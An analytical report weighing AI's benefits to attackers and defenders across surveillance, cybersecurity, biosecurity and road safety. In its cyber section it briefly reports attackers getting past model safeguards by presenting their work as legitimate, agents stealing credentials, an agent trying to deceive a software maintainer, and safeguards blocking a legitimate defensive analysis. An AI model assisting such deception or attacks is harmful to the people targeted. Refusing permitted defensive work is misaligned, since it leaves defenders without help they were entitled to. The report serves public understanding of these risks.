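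A deeper objection is that the protective technology could itself cause a catastrophe. A government able to stop every terrorist could also suppress all protest. If the wrong people took control of a world government, people would have no other country to flee to or learn from. The system would also be a tempting target for hackers because, as CSET warns, AI could concentrate too much information or control in one place. Bostrom accepts much of this objection, and calls a surveillance system that is built but not fully used "turnkey totalitarianism".

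He replies that engineers could design the system to work only with the permission of several independent groups, and to show officials only what they need to see. He adds that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may not be an option, because a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction within days of a scientific discovery, while building the system would take years. A careful project that begins in calm times might also prevent a more oppressive one that begins in a panic. Finally, he argues that the protection might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism.

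The reply about timing is the strongest, but it applies equally to the safeguards, which also have to be working before the emergency. Independent groups offer little protection if a future ruler can replace their members. The claim that the risk is worth accepting depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose black balls carry a 5% risk of existential catastrophe per century, and surveillance removes four fifths of it, or 4 percentage points. If the surveillance system has a 0.05% chance each year of producing a permanent tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe, it adds about 4.9% over the century, more than it removes. At 0.02% a year, it adds about 2%, less than it removes.

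Commenters on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that criticises the hypothesis, disagree about whether Bostrom advocates mass surveillance. He says civilisation would need it to have a general ability to deal with black balls that empower individuals. But he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says he hasn't judged whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Those measures could prevent some disasters without mass surveillance, but they wouldn't stop people from making a weapon out of household materials.

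Domestic surveillance would do little about Type 2a vulnerabilities, where governments are the danger. Bostrom thinks it could make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens. Preventing such wars would take an institution that could overrule the most powerful governments, and those governments still haven't agreed to create one after decades of nuclear danger.

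## Has AI helped attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity is the best place to test these theories, because both attackers and defenders already use strong AI. So far AI has found a huge number of flaws for defenders to fix, and they have fixed fairly few. Attackers have carried out some largely automated break-ins, but the number of flaws they exploit hasn't grown nearly as fast as the number people publish.

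### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

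Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what happened to the high and critical ones.

| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| The model flagged | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
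| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They and Anthropic found that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real, though about three in ten of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them. The 530 reports include unchecked findings because some maintainers asked for them.

At least one of the repaired flaws was very dangerous. It was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

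### Why repair became the bottleneck

A model can flag thousands of suspected flaws on its own, but people have to do most of the work that follows. Someone must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then must design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

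The number of patches in May may also have been low because maintainers still had time. Security researchers usually give them 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period was left. By November, the 90 days had run out for the early reports. The next table compares the May and November figures for flaws of all severities. The May counts of reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November counts come from the latest totals on the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

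| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week over this period, while maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of them won't be real flaws. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

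An independent count by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger is probably out of date, because Anthropic updates it only occasionally. But most of the reported flaws are still open, whether 217 or 629 have been fixed.

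Companies that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws for one release because it employs the people who maintain Firefox. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. The bottleneck seems to be worst for widely used software that few people are paid to maintain.

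### Can outsiders check the figures?

Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected to Anthropic withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the finding hasn't been altered. It has now released details of flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and other major projects, which is good evidence that the model finds real problems in important software. But most candidates have no fingerprint yet, and a fingerprint can't show whether an unpublished finding is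 serious, so Schneier's complaint still applies to most of them.

By November, the outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But Anthropic says this figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

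Findings that don't go through the outside review can be much less reliable. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and check the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports the results for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl. He found that 19 of 34 reports weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine are awaiting assessment. One project isn't enough to judge the scanner's overall accuracy, but maintainers still have to spend time reviewing false reports.

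VulnCheck also found that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. Some duplicates may be repeated entries, but if VulnCheck is right, the rise is evidence against Rescorla's view that independent searchers rarely find the same flaws. Looking for flaws would then be more useful than he thought, and leaving known ones unrepaired would be more dangerous.

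### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic said that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work and that the group succeeded against "a small number" of the targets. Maschmeyer (2026) notes in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical details needed to check its account, and that an AI company has a reason to play up what its product can do.

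Maschmeyer argues that even on Anthropic's account, AI made the attackers more efficient but not more effective, since they failed against most targets. How much this matters depends on what the attackers want. Suppose human hackers have time to attack three targets, with a 50% chance of breaking into each, while an AI system attacks 30 with a 10% chance each. On average, the AI breaks into three and the humans into 1.5. The AI would suit a thief who is happy with any victim, but a spy who needs files from one particular ministry would do better with the humans, who are five times as likely to get in.

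A breach that came to light in February 2026 also fits this pattern. A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. Maschmeyer observes that another group had stolen more than 15 times as much from the same government a month earlier without AI. The amount of data was therefore unremarkable, but AI may have let less skilled people steal it. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Google has also confirmed that attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

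Tests suggest that these cases understate what newer models could do. The UK's AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. In results from May, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

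Such abilities can appear suddenly because a long attack requires success at many steps. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, its chance of completing the attack would be its success rate per step raised to the 32nd power. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete 3% of its attacks. At 95% it would complete 19%, and at about 98.4% it would complete 60%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often try again, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

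In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. However, the model's 6 successes in 10 attempts at the simulated network attack don't imply that it would break into 60% of real companies. The simulation starts after the intruder has got in, and ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely.

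### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

Most tests measure attack or defence alone, but *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which two AI teams competed on a hacking practice site. Each team had one agent defending a vulnerable computer and another attacking the opponent's identical computer. The defender could change anything on its own machine, while the attacker started with only its target's network address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

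| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Patching a flaw was clearly easier than breaking in. If the two were equally easy, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep their services fully available, and counting those cases as failures eliminated the defenders' advantage. Hospitals test patches before installing them because a patch can disrupt services.

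Attackers got into 13 of the 46 computers (28%), not 85% of them. Many teams missed the strictest standard because they patched nothing, even though nobody had broken into their computers.

With so few matches, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides were equal either. Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than 2026 models, and a 15-minute game leaves out the time it takes to get a patch approved and installed. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for the company that makes the software that ran the agents, and in their paper they urge defenders to adopt such tools. The contest is most useful as a warning about benchmarks that count patches and ignore what the patches break.

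### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, we'd expect them to exploit more flaws, and to do so sooner. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) looked for both effects in VulnCheck's data. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers are getting faster.

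But the fastest attacks haven't become more common. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. That share then fell back to 23.4%. The median can drop without any change in the fastest attacks, for example if attackers spend less time on very old flaws.

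The discovery of security flaws has grown much faster than their exploitation. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the recent rise in serious published flaws, but says there may be other causes. Attackers can also exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so exploitation may still catch up.

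Data from Rapid7 (2026), another security company, are less reassuring. It confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. The two companies use different samples, and both sell protection against such attacks.

Garrity also tracked 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. He concludes that warnings about AI-assisted discovery have been overblown, and that giving defenders better models will probably help them more than it helps attackers. The low rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. It also leaves out flaws that criminals find with AI and keep to themselves.

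The closest data on actual harm come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that the median time to patch rose to 43 days; Tenable gives 32 days for the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%.

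These figures suggest that AI hasn't yet caused the surge in attacks that some people feared, though they don't measure how much money people lost or how many breaches AI caused or prevented. Defenders don't deserve much credit for this, because they have become slower at installing available patches.

### What the experts expect

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws and write exploits, and make those steps faster. Defenders' work is harder to speed up, because they have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. The report suggests that AI could give defenders a structural advantage in the longer term, because they can see far more of their own systems than an intruder can. The report comes from a rapid consultation,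 which by design makes no formal findings.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had on balance helped defenders up to September 2025, but that three developments could change that. AI might become able to run whole attacks without people, and its mistakes might matter less to attackers, who can tolerate more collateral damage. The best models might also become so expensive to run that defenders couldn't afford to use them everywhere.

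If a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems has to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker can spend $10,000 searching just one. This cost difference is much less of a problem for shared software than for the custom systems each company builds for itself, because one search of a library like wolfSSL can protect everyone who uses it.

Maschmeyer is the most confident that defenders will win in the long run. He argues that attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is good at detection but struggles to deceive or invent anything new. He expects large organisations to become harder to attack, while small ones that can't afford strong defences will suffer more. He accepts in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that attackers will have a short-term opportunity until defenders catch up in adopting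 AI.

| Assessment | So far or in the near term | In the longer term |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Attackers gain more | Defenders could gain the advantage if they invest enough |
| CNAS | AI has helped defenders on balance | Attackers could gain more |
| Maschmeyer | Attackers can exploit slow adoption | Large organisations gain, small ones suffer |
| CSET | No single answer | Defenders could gain more if they keep up with new flaws |

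Maschmeyer's theory depends on AI staying bad at deception and invention, which he considers an intrinsic limit of today's language models. The events of 2026 only partly support him. He notes that Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents because they were so noisy, taking about 17,600 actions in four days. But he also acknowledges that the same agents found a previously unknown flaw by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat familiar attacks. They also stole credentials before anyone stopped them. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer and failed, though newer models may well do better.

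### Is the head start long enough?

Project Glasswing can protect people only if defenders fix their software before attackers get similar models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

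Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, so a gap of that size would mean an equally capable open model arrives between early August and early November. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was so far above the earlier trend. In July, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reported that it still outperformed the previous leading open model and helped with attacks without refusing.

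Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. The groups behind the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach used closed ones by falsely presenting the work as legitimate. So the head start also depends on how well companies prevent misuse of the models they sell.

Four months can be enough time to fix one flaw. Suppose it takes 30 days to check and report it and two weeks to write a patch. If half of the affected organisations then install the patch within 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, they are protected from the flaw after about 87 days. The other half are still exposed, and attackers can now study the patch. If the maintainer takes the full 90 days to produce a patch, even the faster half will miss a four-month deadline.

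Most flaws don't move through the process that smoothly. In early November, roughly 28,000 of Anthropic's candidate flaws had neither received an outside review nor been sent to a maintainer. Many will turn out to be harmless or false, but an attacker with a similar model could look for the real ones too.

Defenders would also have to repeat the effort with every new model. Suppose each one reveals 1,000 flaws that its predecessors missed. If maintainers can fix 900 before similar capability spreads, attackers can exploit the remaining 100 each time. If they fix only 12%, the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that had patches by November, 880 remain. A longer head start would help, as would paying more maintainers or using AI to catch flaws before software is released. Anthropic expects catching flaws before release to make software far safer eventually, though it would do little for old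 code still in use.

The spread of capable models can also help defenders, most of whom aren't in Project Glasswing. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and it had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

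## Does AI help more to cause epidemics or to stop them?

Biological attacks are very rare, so researchers have far fewer incidents to count than in cybersecurity. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Researchers therefore rely on laboratory trials, tests of models' biological knowledge, and forecasts. These suggest that AI currently helps people much more with planning an attack than with carrying one out. AI can also speed up parts of the response to an epidemic, but it helps least with the slowest parts, which are trials, manufacture and delivery.

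### Planning is easier than laboratory work

An attacker would have to make a plan, obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work, and then produce and use the weapon. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with the early research, but that the later stages need special equipment and skills that take years of practice.

An attempt to cause an epidemic fails if any stage fails, which protects the public. In Olvera's example, seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working give an overall chance of about 0.8%. Raising two of them to 70% increases the overall chance to only 1.5%, but raising all seven increases it to 8%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps only with planning or also with laboratory work.

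### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus, and the researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions.

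The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

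The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker would, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already there and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined person might keep trying for years.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because bad advice seems to have held the participants back as well as inexperience. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Newer models will probably do more to reduce such errors than to make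 up for a lack of laboratory practice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models.

### What newer models can do

Newer models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, Hindustan Times reports. The novices would have done better by copying a good model's answers, so people don't get everything they could from these systems. Even so, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That is a far larger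 effect than the laboratory trial found.

Developers have also reported growing effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies. Anthropic found no significant benefit from Claude 3 in 2024, but in 2025 it found that people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. In its 2026 test of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The exercises differed from year to year, so the results don't show a trend, but they make it hard to argue that AI offers no more help than a search engine.

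The choice of baseline matters here as well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using Reflection's new model, Beam, and others using Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a model that helps no more than one already available adds little danger. But if every company compares its model with the previous one, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. The trial also involved no laboratory work, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

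AI may eventually do some of the work that novices find hard. Leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on the computer-based tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), and one OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble pieces of DNA. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the novice trial, warns that agents could let people use specialised biological software without the usual expertise. A robot still needs a laboratory, and the laboratory's owners can check what customers ask it to make. But someone who had a robot and a laboratory would depend much less on manual skill.

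### Forecasts with and without safeguards

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions. The table gives the experts' median answers, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column shows the total risk over ten years if the yearly risk stayed the same.

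| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The safeguards apply to the influenza scenario, so the 0.4% should be compared with 1.25%. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline in that scenario, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 90% of the increase. Few other studies have estimated a danger from AI both with and without protection.

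The 0.4% figure depends on safeguards that don't fully exist. Companies would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and prevent jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Major economies would also have to require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Capable open-weight models are already available, and companies can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

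The condition for the 1.5% scenario, by contrast, has already been met. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now five times the baseline.

A later survey gives good reason to doubt that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test, and their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different forecasters, and the survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if passing the test had multiplied the danger by five, one would expect a higher figure.

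The same forecasters had predicted that 27% of the trial's AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, at 40% and 30%. When the forecasters learned the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

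It's reasonable to give a laboratory trial more weight than a written test. But these are still judgements about an event with almost no track record, and the middle half of the original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The safeguards in the first study also do nothing beyond restricting misuse. Its participants weren't asked how much AI might reduce the danger by helping people detect outbreaks or make vaccines, so the study estimates only part of AI's net effect.

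### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so these companies have a chance to stop an attacker who has a good plan. A supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to make the sequence. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies do this voluntarily, at a cost, and may lose orders to rivals that skip the checks.

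AI can make screening less reliable by designing a sequence that works like a known toxin but doesn't look like one. It can also help fix that weakness. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that common screening software missed many AI-redesigned sequences, and worked with the software's makers to improve it before making the problem public in 2025. The new versions catch most but not all of those sequences. Suppliers are using them, which makes this one of the clearest protective results so far, although the improvement mostly restores protection that AI had weakened.

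Better screening software only helps if DNA suppliers use it. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the policy but says it leaves loopholes. The policy also gives most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology without enough money to do it.

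Buyers without federal funding remain outside the rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with a text that already exists. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a Senate bill from January 2026 would require every gene synthesis provider to screen. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that other countries might follow without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The world is still far from the legal requirement that the forecasters assumed when they lowered their estimate to 0.4%.

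### From the first case to the last dose

If screening fails, or an epidemic starts naturally, public health agencies have to detect the outbreak and respond. AI can help at every stage, but much less at some than at others.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time or money |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the outbreak | Finding patterns in medical reports and genetic data | Collecting samples and persuading officials to act |
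| Designing a vaccine or drug | Proposing and ranking candidates | Testing them in cells and animals |
| Trials | Choosing sites, preparing documents and analysing results | Waiting to see who falls ill or has side effects |
| Manufacture | Planning production and finding faults | Building factories and checking each batch |
| Delivery | Predicting where people will need doses | Paying staff, running clinics and winning trust |

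Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow quickly. If infections double every five days, an alarm ten days sooner lets the response begin with a quarter as many people infected. Software has detected outbreaks for years. On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports for signs of disease, warned its customers about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The World Health Organization's China office learned of them the same day from a public notice. Covid-19 still became a pandemic, partly because an early alarm couldn't show how easily the disease spread, and partly because many governments waited for more evidence.

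Newer systems may give officials more information. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire. That could be useful in a remote clinic, but the company's claim is not evidence that the model has stopped an outbreak.

AI may be most impressive at designing vaccines, but design wasn't the main delay in 2020. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine about 11 months later. AI could save far more design time on diseases such as HIV, for which researchers still don't know what vaccine to design. It might also help them prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak begins.

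A few computer-designed products have reached patients. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine built around a computer-designed protein. Its designers used older methods than today's generative AI, and the vaccine arrived about 18 months after the first Covid-19 vaccines. More recently, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't cure, but they are far from approval as medicines.

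AI can also improve everyday laboratory methods. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to see whether GPT-5 could make a standard method of copying DNA more efficient. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism for doing so. More efficient methods help vaccine researchers, but also anyone else who uses them.

Trials are harder to speed up. Suppose a vaccine trial has 30,000 volunteers, half of whom get a placebo, and needs about 150 infections in the placebo group to show whether the vaccine works. That takes one month if 1% of unvaccinated people catch the disease each month, but ten months if only 0.1% do. AI could help researchers choose places where infections are about to rise, which might save months. But it can't shorten the wait for side effects that take half a year to appear.

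Manufacturing can begin before a trial ends if someone accepts the financial risk. In 2020 governments paid companies to produce vaccines that hadn't yet been shown to work. This saved months, but the doses would have been worthless if the trials had failed. An AI model that predicted more accurately which candidates would succeed could reduce this risk, but governments would still have to pay for production before the results were known, and companies would still need factories to make the doses.

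### How much protection would be enough?

The experts' forecasts allow a rough break-even calculation for epidemics. Suppose the chance of a natural epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is 3% a year. That may be too low, since the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, HIV and Covid-19 each killed far more people than that. Adding the experts' 0.3% baseline for human-caused epidemics gives a total of about 3.3% a year.

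If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and nobody added safeguards, the total would rise to 4.25%. AI-aided defences would then have to prevent 22% of all these epidemics, natural and human-caused, to bring the total back to 3.3%. With the safeguards, the total would be 3.4%, and the defences would have to prevent only 3% of the epidemics. Better detection alone might achieve that. Preventing 22% would probably also take large reserves of vaccine capacity.

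This calculation counts every large epidemic equally. A pathogen that someone chose or altered to do harm might kill many more people than a typical natural one, so AI could reduce the number of epidemics and still increase the expected number of deaths. The calculation also assumes that the defences arrive as soon as the danger does.

AI's help in stopping epidemics depends heavily on spending that AI doesn't replace. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which aims to detect threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share consists of computing, model access and technical support, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. These resources suit detection and design, where AI is already strongest, but they don't pay for nurses, stockpiles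 or spare factories.

According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Trump administration has cut some biodefence funding and oversight, and important federal posts are vacant. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness. Those investments would protect people from natural, accidental and deliberate epidemics, and governments could make them without waiting for better AI.

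## Is AI already preventing everyday deaths?

A few narrow AI tools probably save lives already. Road crashes, cancers and floods are common enough for researchers to compare results with and without AI, whereas large epidemics are too rare for anyone to count how many AI has caused or prevented. But very few studies have counted deaths. Most have measured something that comes earlier, such as injuries, tumours or forecasting errors.

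### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while its own cars had about three. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent.

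| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it.

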